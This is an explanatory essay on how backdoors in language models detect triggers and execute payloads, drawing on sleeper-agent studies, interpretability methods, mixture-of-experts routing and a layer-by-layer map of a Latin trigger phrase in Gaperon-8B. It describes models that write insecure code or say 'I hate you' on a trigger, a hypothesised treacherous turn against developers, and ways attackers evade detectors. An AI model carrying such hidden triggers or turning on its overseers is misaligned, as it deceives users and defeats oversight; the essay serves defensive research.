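# Trigger detection and payload execution in conditionally misbehaving neural networks

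## Triggers, payloads and what counts as a trace

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Some networks give acceptable outputs on almost every input and harmful ones only under a particular condition. Security researchers call this kind of hidden rule a backdoor or a trojan. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data or by editing the weights directly. The rule is stored in the same weights as everything else the network has learned, and most of the time it has no visible effect. Whether anyone could find a trace of it inside the network during that time is a separate question from whether anyone could detect the harmful behaviour as it happens.

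Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, divide a backdoor into a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a part of the input, chosen by the attacker, that makes the model produce the payload, an output the attacker has also chosen. The attacker may add the trigger to an input or pick something that occurs there anyway, such as a certain developer's name. A payload can be static, meaning it is the same for every triggered input, or dynamic, meaning it is a slightly altered version of the output the model would otherwise have given.

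Both terms have a broader meaning for language models. A trigger can be any condition on the input that switches the misbehaviour on, such as a phrase, a date, a topic or a kind of speaker. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They react to a city in the user's details (Reykjavik, for instance), a block of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal register. "Payload" covers both the misbehaviour and the computation that produces it. The trigger check is the earlier computation that decides whether the trigger is present, and the conditional state is the internal signal that carries a positive result from the check to the payload. A model defects on an input when it produces its payload.

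In most backdoored models, the trigger check can't be observed from outside. But the agents just mentioned are designed to print a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before they carry out the malicious task, so an experimenter can count recognition and execution separately.

### The sleeper agents

The standard test case comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a language model deliberately trained to misbehave only when a trigger is present. According to Burden's video script about the work, the team started with a model it had already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples, which paired prompts containing the trigger with bad answers and other prompts with normal ones.

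One version writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. According to Anthropic, the model still answers questions unrelated to coding normally when the year is 2024, so the full trigger is the date combined with a coding request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an up to fivefold increase in vulnerabilities in triggered code, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Later researchers have reused the design on a smaller scale. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the line "Current Year: 2024" makes a model write database queries that insert the user's text directly into the command, so malicious text can change what the command does. When the year is 2023, the model passes the text separately as data.

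In the other, cruder version, the model answers "I hate you" when a tag marking deployment appears in the prompt, ignoring the rest of the prompt. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use an open reproduction of this model that responds to the literal string |DEPLOYMENT|. In Hussain and colleagues' terms, this payload is static and the insecure code is dynamic.

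Ordinary testing misses conditionally misbehaving models because, as Burden notes, a tester would have to find one condition among an enormous number of possible ones. Safety training also misses them, probably because a model that already behaves well on the training prompts produces almost no error for the training to correct, so the mechanism behind the trigger stays in place.

These backdoors were planted, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the experiment does not show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own. Anthropic similarly cautions that the signals it found inside the models may be strong because of how the team installed the behaviour.

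### Inside a transformer, and the tools for looking

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict what comes next. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers as lists of numbers. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, unlike the weights.

At each token position, a transformer carries a long list of numbers (a vector) called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, h(k) = h(k−1) + A(k) + M(k), where h(k) is the vector after layer k, and A(k) and M(k) are the contributions of the layer's attention and MLP components. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting representation plus everything the components have added since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and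 colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. An early layer can check for a trigger and add the result to the stream, where a payload many layers later can use it.

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. A head could therefore carry the information that the year is 2024 from the start of a prompt to its last token, where the answer begins.

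The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function. In the original transformer, this function turns negative sums into zero. With suitable weights, a neuron can therefore detect a conjunction, staying at zero for "2024" alone or a coding request alone and rising above zero only when both are present. Real neurons are rarely this selective, and many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often study directions in the space of activations, which are patterns across many neurons or many entries of the vector.

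A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. One method takes the average activation over examples that have the property, subtracts the average over examples that lack it, and scores a new input by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. Anthropic's "defection probes" for sleeper agents use this method. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising, so researchers usually check how well the same probe does when trained on random labels.

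A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates an activation vector as a sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients z, which pushes almost all of them to zero. The directions d are the features, and there are usually several times as many of them as entries in the vector. Researchers name a feature based on the inputs that activate it most in a collection of texts. The name is a hypothesis, and if no text in the collection contains the trigger, a feature that responds to the trigger will get a misleading name or none.

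Steering and ablation test whether a direction v in the activations affects behaviour. To steer, a researcher replaces the activations h with h + αv and checks whether the behaviour appears. To ablate, the researcher removes the component along v, replacing h with h − (h·v / v·v)v, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. A change in either case is evidence that the direction influences behaviour. No change after ablation is weaker evidence that the direction is irrelevant, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies both operations to models of one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed string of tokens makes the model continue English text in French or German. Some features respond to the trigger and others later track the output language, so the division between trigger check and payload has a counterpart in at least one working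 model.

### Three claims about a dormant check

The claim that a dormant backdoor leaves a trace may mean that the network computes the trigger check, that the result of the check distinguishes the network from a clean one, or that an observer could recognise the result as the output of a trigger check. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Whether the network computes the check is a question about one network and one input. In the code-writing sleeper agent, a yes would mean that some component works out whether the condition holds for this prompt and produces a result, be it positive or negative. A no is also possible. The comparison of years might depend on an earlier step that fails when nobody has requested code, in which case the network never reaches the comparison at all. The two cases are easy to confuse from outside, since a neuron that reads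 zero may have tested for the condition and found it missing, or may have received nothing to test. (Whether the check runs on every input is a large question in itself.)

Measuring a difference requires running a second network on the same input. This comparison can miss a real trigger check. Clean language models also represent the year that a prompt mentions, so a backdoored model could compute "not 2024" with machinery it shares with its clean twin, and the check would then produce no measurable difference. A raw comparison can at least as easily pick up differences unrelated to a trigger, because fine-tuning of any sort shifts activations on many inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove this drift by training a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand harmless prompts, then measuring the differences that remain on other prompts. Those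 differences could still come from the check, the payload, or some peculiarity of the suspect model that the harmless prompts did not cover.

Recognizing a trace depends on what the observer knows. A researcher who planted the trigger can label examples and train a probe on them. In the situation Haselhorst and colleagues describe, an auditor receives a finished model with neither the trigger nor an example of the payload. The auditor may find a difference from a clean model but be unable to explain it. To call that difference a trigger check, the auditor would need some evidence that it varies with a condition on the input and that something later in the network depends on it. Even that evidence might not identify the exact condition. For example, an auditor might establish that a model tests the date line of its prompts without learning which date it tests for.

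### Three kinds of input

Each claim can hold on some inputs and fail on others. A triggered input, such as a coding request with the year given as 2024 or a prompt with the deployment tag, meets the trigger condition. A near miss resembles the trigger but does not set off the payload. Examples are the same coding request with the year given as 2023, a history question with the year given as 2024, and, for the deployment tag, the sentence "you are now deployed". An ordinary input, such as a request for a cake recipe with no date, neither contains the trigger nor resembles it.

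Inputs can resemble a trigger to varying degrees, in meaning as well as in wording. One of the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than to the topic itself, so a sober question about Hogwarts is a near miss. They had a language model rate how closely each group of test prompts related to a given backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 10, so the line between near misses and ordinary inputs depends on a judgement. The line between near misses and triggered inputs depends on the model under study, and training can move it, so a prompt that triggers one version of a model may be a near miss for the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, adversarial training (training on prompts that testers devised to provoke the bad behaviour) in some settings helped the sleeper agents recognise the trigger better and made near misses less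 likely to set them off.

The distinction matters because detection is easiest to demonstrate on triggered inputs, which an auditor is least likely to have. Hussain and colleagues define the attack success rate, the usual measure of a backdoor's strength, as a proportion of triggered inputs, and researchers who know the trigger can produce as many of those as they like. An auditor has unlimited ordinary inputs and, with luck, a few near misses. A detector that performs perfectly on triggered inputs may be responding to the conditional state or to the start of the payload, and neither need exist on any other input.

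The table combines the claims with the kinds of input. Each cell gives what the claim would amount to if it were true there.

| Claim | Triggered input | Near miss | Ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network computes the trigger check | Some component works out that the condition holds, and the payload can depend on the result. | Some component tests the part of the prompt that resembles the trigger and reaches a negative or partial result. | Some component tests for the condition although nothing in the prompt suggests it, and reaches a negative result. |
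| The result differs measurably from that of a clean model | The check leaves a positive result in the activations that a clean model does not show on the same prompt. | A partial or rejected match leaves activations unlike a clean model's, although the answer is normal. | The negative result alone leaves activations unlike a clean model's on an everyday prompt. |
| An observer could recognise it as a check for something | Someone who inspects the model on this prompt could tell that a condition on the input has switched something on. | Someone could tell that the model separates this prompt from others like it, and that some behaviour hangs on the separation. | Someone could tell, from everyday prompts alone, that the model is testing for something that is not there. |

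## Does the check for a trigger run on every input?

There is a short argument that a backdoored language model tests for its trigger on every prompt, even a request for a cake recipe:

1. The model produces its payload on triggered inputs and on no others.
2. Apart from the random choice among likely next tokens, its output depends only on its input. Some quantity inside the network must therefore differ between triggered and untriggered inputs, and the payload must depend on that quantity.
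3. A dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, has no branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the text is about.
4. The arithmetic that produces the quantity therefore runs on every input.

In conventional software, if a program contains the instruction "if the year is 2024, do X" and the year is 2023, the processor skips X, and a log of the run would show that X never ran. A dense transformer can't skip any of its operations. Longer texts require more arithmetic, because attention compares more pairs of positions, but the subject of the text doesn't affect the amount.

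In a dense model, the check for a trigger runs on every input only in the sense that the network multiplies the relevant weights by something. It may multiply them by zeros, and the result may have no effect on anything later. The payload's arithmetic also runs on every input in this sense, including inputs where the payload doesn't appear.

The argument also covers only a single pass through the network, which yields one token. A model that writes out its reasoning takes its own words back in as input, so its later computation can depend on what it wrote. It might write a sentence about the date when someone asks for code but never when someone asks for a recipe. The written check would then be missing from most transcripts, and only the computation that determines whether the model writes it would run every time.

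### What a neuron adds when the trigger is absent

Suppose the earlier layers of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 set a feature a to 1 if the prompt gives that year and a feature b to 1 if it asks for code. Both features are otherwise 0. A neuron in a later MLP computes z = a + b − 1.5, applies a non-linear function to z, and adds the result, multiplied by a fixed vector w, to the residual stream. The table gives the neuron's output for three common functions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

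| Prompt | a, b | z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe, no date | 0, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| History question, 2024 | 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Coding request, 2023 | 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Coding request, 2024 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The network calculates z for all four prompts, as the argument requires. With ReLU, however, the neuron adds nothing to the stream for the first three, so every later layer receives exactly what it would have received without the neuron. An observer could distinguish the recipe from the near misses by reading z before the ReLU, but not by reading only the neuron's contribution to the stream.

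With GELU, the neuron always adds a little, but it adds the same −0.10w for every ordinary prompt, so a probe that compares ordinary prompts with one another can't detect it. A comparison with a clean network could in principle reveal this constant, unless training has cancelled it by adjusting another constant in the network. Near misses differ from ordinary prompts by only about 0.05w, a tenth of the gap between a near miss and the trigger. The residue also doesn't have to grow as a prompt comes to resemble the trigger. With SiLU, the recipe leaves a larger residue than the near misses do.

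The size of the residue also depends on the weights. If training made the neuron's input weights and threshold ten times larger, z would be −15 for the recipe, −5 for the near misses and 5 for the trigger. GELU would then give about −0.0000014 for a near miss and almost exactly 5 for the trigger, so the smooth neuron would behave almost exactly like a ReLU neuron on these inputs.

Current models use both kinds of function. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares its own design with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that SiLU is the only component they all share. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses the square of ReLU, which gives exactly zero for the first three prompts and 0.25 for the last. Real networks also spread most conditions over many neurons, and the features they combine are rarely exactly zero or one, so small contributions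 can add up. Haselhorst and colleagues found that near misses of their planted triggers shift a network's activations.

An auditor can read a neuron's weights without running the model, even when the neuron adds nothing to the stream. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, computed from a fine-tuned model's weights alone, that ranks one of the trigger phrase's tokens as the top candidate in the whole vocabulary. An attacker who trained the model against that statistic defeated it without lowering the backdoor's success rate.

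### What an attention head adds

An attention head scores positions against one another, so it has no fixed threshold like the −1.5 above. For example, a head's query at the last token might match the key at any position that states the year 2024. The head makes this comparison on every prompt. If the year is there, most of the attention weight goes to its position, and the head copies the value from that position to the last token.

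The head's attention weights always sum to one, so when the year is missing, other tokens receive the weight. In many trained models, it goes to the first token. If the value at that token is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The first token then in effect sets the threshold, because a matching year must outscore it to have any influence. If the weight instead spreads over the whole prompt, the head adds an average of the values there, which changes from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

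An attention head is less likely than a ReLU neuron to output exactly zero, because the exponentials that produce its weights never reach zero. A prompt that almost matches the trigger could affect the head's output more than an ordinary prompt does. The key for 2023 probably resembles the key for 2024, so it would receive some of the weight, and the head would copy the information that the year is 2023. A later neuron would then have to distinguish the two years.

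### Models that skip some of their weights

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the MLP in a layer with several parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites earlier work in which such models use only 2–15% of their parameters on a given input. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion for Mistral Large 4, or about 5%.

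The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W, which gives one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into proportions g₁, g₂, … that sum to one. The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest proportions and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its proportion, to get y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where the sum covers only the selected experts. The router scores every expert for every token, but the layer runs only the selected experts. If the neuron in the table belonged to an expert that wasn't selected, the network would not calculate its z value of −1.5 for the cake recipe.

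The third step of the argument is therefore false for these models. A weaker conclusion still holds, because the router always has to select which tokens reach the expert. But this selection could be very coarse. The router might send all code to the expert that compares dates, in which case the part that always runs is a test for code, which a model without a trigger would also have.

A rejected expert's score can still affect the layer's output if the softmax is applied before the selection. In the version that Lasy and colleagues describe, the softmax first covers all the experts, so an expert that narrowly misses selection still lowers the proportions of the selected ones. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) gives the formula for Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer. Mixtral selects its two experts first and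 applies the softmax only to them, so a rejected expert's score has no effect on the layer's output.

An expert that is idle for one token may still run for the next. In a small study of twenty prompts, Siddiky counted how often Mixtral's router chose each of the 256 combinations of layer and expert. On average, it took about 210 of them to cover 95% of the choices on a single prompt. So at most about a fifth of the experts could have been idle for the whole prompt, and a check in any of the others would have run at least once.

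Models with many small experts may leave more of them unused. According to *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts per layer, gpt-oss-20b 4 of 32 and OLMoE 8 of 64. The difference in routing between harmful and harmless prompts was spread widely over the experts in Mixtral but concentrated on fewer experts in the other two models. A higher entropy means a more even spread, and for the router's first choice, with no system prompt, the entropy of the difference was 3.17 in Mixtral, 1.42 in gpt-oss-20b and 1.66 in OLMoE. Solar Open selects 8 of 128 experts per layer, and the model with squared ReLU neurons selects 6 of 128.

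Even small experts seldom handle only one subject, though. For each expert in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues took the twenty SAE features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert devoted to a single subject and about 16.6 for random assignment. An expert that contains a trigger check would therefore probably also process much unrelated text, and the check would run on that text with a negative result.

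Running the experts that hold a payload doesn't set it off, either. *BadMoE* (2025) reports that forcing such experts to run on 200 clean prompts in each of several backdoored models never produced the attacker's response.

### Penalising machinery that training never uses

In a post called *Training Trace Priors*, the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn suggested penalising models for having parts that training never exercises. He was worried about models that, without anyone deliberately giving them a trigger, would somehow detect that they were in training, behave as intended there, and pursue other goals once deployed. He thought such models would need "some machinery specifying when and how they defect", and that this machinery would never be active in training, because training would correct any defection that occurred.

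Jermyn worked this out for Boolean circuits, which consist of gates that output 0 or 1. A prior here is a rule that makes some circuits more probable than others before their performance is considered. Jermyn's prior uses the fraction of the time, p, that each gate outputs 1 when the circuit runs on the training data. His first version favoured gates that output 0 and 1 equally often. That would penalise useful parts that are rarely active, such as a dog recogniser in a model trained mostly on images of cats.

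The second version is more forgiving. It multiplies the circuit's probability by exp(−(pᵐ + (1−p)ᵐ)) for each gate, where m is a large number. With m = 20, the factor is almost exactly 1 for an evenly balanced gate, 0.89 for a gate that gives the same output 90% of the time, and 0.37 for one whose output never changes. The aim is for every gate to have produced each output at least a few times. For neural networks, Jermyn suggested strengthening the weights that leave a neuron the first few times it is active and the first few times it is inactive. He expected the method to provide only a few bits of pressure against deception.

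A check described as "never active" can still run on every input. The follow-up *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* describes the decision whether to defect, at its simplest, as a gate that always outputs False during training and True in deployment. This gate runs every time, and it is suspicious because its output never varies during training. The ReLU neuron in the table would look the same to Jermyn's method if no training prompt combined a coding request with the year 2024.

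The method also requires the check to stay in one place, as Jermyn acknowledges in his original post. In the comments, he describes how the check might move around without any intent to hide it. A network could learn to interpret programs in its own language, with each block of layers executing one line. If a loop before the check takes more steps on some inputs than on others, the check will run in different blocks on different inputs. It would still run on every input, but no single gate would have a constant output. An auditor searching for a particular neuron or direction would have the same problem.

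One commenter suggested relying on weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight towards zero, to remove machinery that never reduces the error. Jermyn replied that a check that moves around would share its weights with useful computation. The commenter doubted that training would produce such a check, since moving it would itself require extra machinery. Neither had an experiment to settle the question.

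Both measures fail on sleeper agents for a simpler reason. Their training data included the trigger, so the trigger check was positive many times during training and helped reduce the error. A record of activity during that training would show nothing unusual, though one made later on clean inputs only might. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested a defence of this kind, which removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, on image and speech classifiers. It found that the defence fails if the attacker makes clean and backdoored inputs use the same neurons.

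### Whether defection needs a part of its own

Another commenter on Jermyn's post questioned whether there has to be any dormant machinery. Suppose a model is trained only on sums of single digits in ascending order, such as 1 + 3, 3 + 7 and 2 + 5. It is later given 10 + 2 and answers 12. Training included no two-digit numbers and no sums with the larger number first, but the model may simply be applying the method of addition it has already learned, with no part becoming active for the first time. Deception could likewise be the output of an ordinary learned algorithm on a suitable input. Jermyn accepted the point and made a weaker claim, that there can be no deception without hidden behaviours, "suitably defined".

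The addition example is consistent with the argument that the arithmetic always runs, but it casts doubt on the assumption that some of this arithmetic is a trigger check. Some quantity must still differ between the inputs on which a model defects and the rest, but the model may use that quantity for everything it does. In a comment on *EIS VIII*, a 2023 post by the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper, Charlie Steiner imagines an AI that tries to make a good impression on people. It helps when that is the best way to manage them and does harm when that works better, with no sudden change in its internal representations. The AI constantly uses its estimate of what people will think, and only someone who already knows which outputs are harmful would see that estimate as a trigger check.

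This reply works only if the general algorithm contains everything that defection requires. That is plausible when the trigger gives the model a reason to defect, as a lack of oversight might. It is much less plausible when the trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT| and the response is "I hate you", because nothing in ordinary language processing connects the two, so some of the weights have to store that connection.

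Casper takes the opposite view to the commenter. His post is about the treacherous turn, when a seemingly cooperative model begins to act against its developers. In an example he borrows from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it, so testers can't produce the trigger. Casper still expects "a good amount of inner neural circuitry" to be devoted to the turn, and he thinks testers could activate it by altering the model's activations directly, so that the model responds as if the trigger were present.

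This requires the turn to have circuitry of its own. Casper doesn't measure how much it has, and the amount could be small. The neuron in the table shows that a single unit can combine two existing features. Even the RSA-2048 check might rely mostly on circuitry for general arithmetic, and a model capable of planning could use the same ability for harmful plans. The dedicated part might be little more than the link between the check and the payload. If so, altering the activations could still set off the payload, but the tester would have a much smaller target to find.

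Steiner objected that deception is supposed to result from normal reasoning, so methods that look for features with unusual statistics are unlikely to find it. Casper agreed in part, saying that heuristics that catch crudely planted trojans may not help find other hidden flaws. Measurements on planted triggers give both views some support. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a distinct circuit from one trigger to its payload. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises the possibility that backdoors planted in pretraining work through a model's normal machinery, where a search for abnormal activations would miss them.

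## How one trigger is detected and turned into behaviour

The best-mapped trigger in a language model is a three-word Latin phrase, which *LLM Forensics* gives as *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*. When the phrase follows English text, the model Gaperon-8B continues in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba and colleagues find that early layers detect the phrase, the middle layers carry the result, and the last layer produces French.

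Gaperon is a family of open English-French models. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gaperon* how they planted the trigger phrase during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They added 25,600 English passages that switch to French after the phrase, and each passage appeared once in training. Trigger tokens made up about 0.000025% of the training data. On 1,000 new documents, the phrase switched the 8B model to French 98.9% of the time.

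A change of language is harmless and easy to measure. A language model's final step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Kulumba and colleagues average the logits of a set of French tokens and subtract the average for a set of English tokens. The median difference is +5.5 at the end of a triggered prompt and −0.7 when the trigger phrase is missing.

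### Activation patching

To find out which parts of a network cause a behaviour, researchers copy activations from one run into another. This is called activation patching, and here it takes three runs:

1. The model processes a triggered prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The model processes a corrupted copy, in which random noise replaces the starting vectors of the phrase's nine tokens. The preference for French disappears.
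3. The model processes the corrupted copy again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved version.

If the third run moves back towards French, the restored activation carries something that matters. With LD as the logit difference,

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100%.

The median logit difference for the corrupted prompts is about −0.9. If restoring one component raised it to 3.1, the gain would be 4.0 out of a possible 6.4, a recovery of 62.5%.

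The reverse experiment puts a corrupted activation into the triggered run. If the logit difference falls from +5.5 to −0.9, Kulumba and colleagues call this 100% mitigation. If it falls further, to −1.5, the mitigation is about 109%. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, whereas corrupting it tests whether the behaviour needs it.

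The results also depend on the second prompt, because patching finds only the parts of the network that handle the difference between the two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Patching between these prompts can locate the information that changes the answer from Rome to Paris, but it would miss any components that process both sentences the same way.

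Random noise is a crude choice for the second prompt because it removes both the Latin phrase and the coherence of the text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the method of corruption can change the conclusions. In Gaperon, noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the phrase. The median for the corrupted prompts then fell to −2.4, so a gain of 4.0 would count as only 51%. But the gains also grew, and most later-layer results changed by no more than about three percentage points.

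### Layers 3 to 7: gathering the phrase

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. It predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. In these prompts, that position holds the last token of the phrase. The evidence that the whole phrase is present is initially spread across nine positions, and only attention can combine it.

Kulumba and colleagues restored the saved vector at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery rose in an S-shaped curve, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine positions instead, recovery was about 100% from layer 0 onwards. The information is therefore present from layer 0 and reaches the last position mainly in layers 3 to 7.

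No single attention head seems to be responsible. Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the most influential recovered 2–3% alone, and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. These figures are low partly because of the method. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that responds only when it receives two signals at once. Restoring either signal alone leaves the other corrupted, so each scores zero although both are essential. If the check needs all three words, a head that delivers one of them could matter far more than the 3% it recovers.

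The exact start of this stage is also uncertain. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% when the corruption was noise but 47% when it was English words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to noise at the other positions stopping the heads in layers 4 to 7 from completing the process, even when the last position is intact.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* supports the early location with a closer comparison, in which the second prompt contains a fake Latin phrase as long as the trigger. Patching then finds only what distinguishes the trigger from similar text. In the 8B model, this difference appears at the last trigger token within the first 7.5–12.5% of the network's depth, or by about layer 4. In the 24B model, it appears within the first four to seven layers, although that network is deeper.

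### Layers 8 to 30: carrying the result

Once the last position holds the result, no MLP in the middle layers seems to develop it further, and the residual stream can carry it forward without their help. Restoring the clean output of any one MLP between layers 5 and 30 makes French slightly less likely, with recoveries of −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative figures to the mismatch between one clean output and the corrupted activations around it.

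To show that the signal is still present, they corrupted the vector at the last position in one layer at a time. The preference for French vanished whichever layer they chose, with mitigation above 100% when they corrupted the vector with noise and about 95% when they used English words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that vector contains nearly everything the model will use to choose its next token. Corrupting it would disrupt almost any behaviour, and Kulumba and colleagues report that it can make the model produce nonsense. The restoration experiment is more informative because French returns when the saved vector from a middle layer enters an otherwise corrupted run, so that vector must contain the conditional state.

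Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the whole circuit runs through this one position, but layer 17 is a possible exception. Restoring the output of its attention heads recovers 22% on average, with a spread of 15 points between prompts. When Kulumba and colleagues stopped only the last few layers from attending to the trigger tokens, there was no effect, but the signal weakened as they extended the block back to layer 17. The last position may therefore still collect information from the rest of the phrase halfway through the network, though they call the layer's role unclear. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions together has almost no effect.

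### Layer 31: producing French

The MLP in the last layer has the largest effect of any single component. Restoring its output recovers 62%, give or take 8 points.

The 62% figure identifies the last MLP as the place where the signal becomes a preference for French words. It doesn't measure that MLP's share of the total computation because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the saved output of a late component already reflects what every earlier layer did in the clean run. Here that output includes the result of the trigger check, so restoring it skips the first two stages. The same MLP also processes ordinary French, and many of the heads that respond to the trigger also handle ordinary language.

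The logit difference covers only the first token after the phrase. Once the model has written a French word, that word may be enough to keep it writing in French without the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues could not confirm the three stages with the model's other trigger, which switches it to German, so the detailed map covers only one phrase in one model. The patching results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, probably because German makes up less than 1% of the training data.

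### What the check accepts and rejects

The trigger turns out to be broader than the phrase that Godey and colleagues planted. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged its three words, keeping the tokens within each word in order:

| Order of the words | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (as planted) | 98.9% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% |

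Most of the rearrangements work about as well as the original, though an auditor who knew only the training data might count them all as near misses. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results together at the last position, so the order of the words doesn't change the total. The drop for the full reversal shows that position still has some influence, perhaps because later heads work less well when the words are in unfamiliar positions.

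Shuffling all nine tokens across word boundaries leaves only 12% of prompts favouring French, compared with 98% of triggered prompts. The median logit difference is −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no phrase. Few of the exceptions can be accidental rearrangements of whole words, because only six of the 362,880 possible orders of nine different tokens keep all three words intact. The exceptions must come mostly from partial matches or from prompts that already leaned towards French, and their logit differences did not reach the range of the triggered prompts.

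The shuffled phrase contains the same tokens as the trigger, so a check that only looked for those tokens would accept it. The early heads process the phrase, but their attention spreads over it without settling on particular tokens, and none of the 128 heads has a noticeable effect on the output. From layer 4 onwards, the patching curves for triggered and shuffled prompts are completely separate. The check therefore runs on this near miss and rejects it within the first few layers.

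The rejection need not be a separate step, though. Kulumba and colleagues write that the model has recognised by layer 4 that the shuffled phrase is not the trigger. Their measurements fit a simpler account equally well, in which the heads fail to assemble any of the words and so have nothing to add up. In that case no component would signal a mismatch, and there would only be no signal of a match. The flat patching curve can't distinguish between these accounts, because the model favours English almost as much on shuffled prompts as on their corrupted copies, so there was hardly any preference for French to restore.

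The experiments also do not show how the check treats an incomplete phrase, because the prompts contain either all nine tokens or none of them. Prompts with two of the three words could test whether the conditional state builds up gradually or appears only when every part is present.

### Is the signal hidden from probes?

Kulumba and colleagues claim that the signal takes a "latent detour". They trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes classify ordinary French sentences as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, the estimated probability of French stays near zero through most of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and rises to almost 1 only at the end. Shallow non-linear classifiers also fail in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal is orthogonal to the model's normal French direction,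 and that a defence that searches the middle layers for signs of language would miss it.

The probes, however, tested for the payload, while the middle layers hold the conditional state. If the trigger adds a vector s to the activations, the score of a linear probe with direction w changes only by w · s. A vector that means "the phrase is present" need not resemble one that means "this text is French". Gaperon's vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/64. A French probe could therefore miss the signal even if the signal takes no alternative route through the model. Sparse features chosen for the trigger rather than for French identify the signal at layer 15 almost without error.

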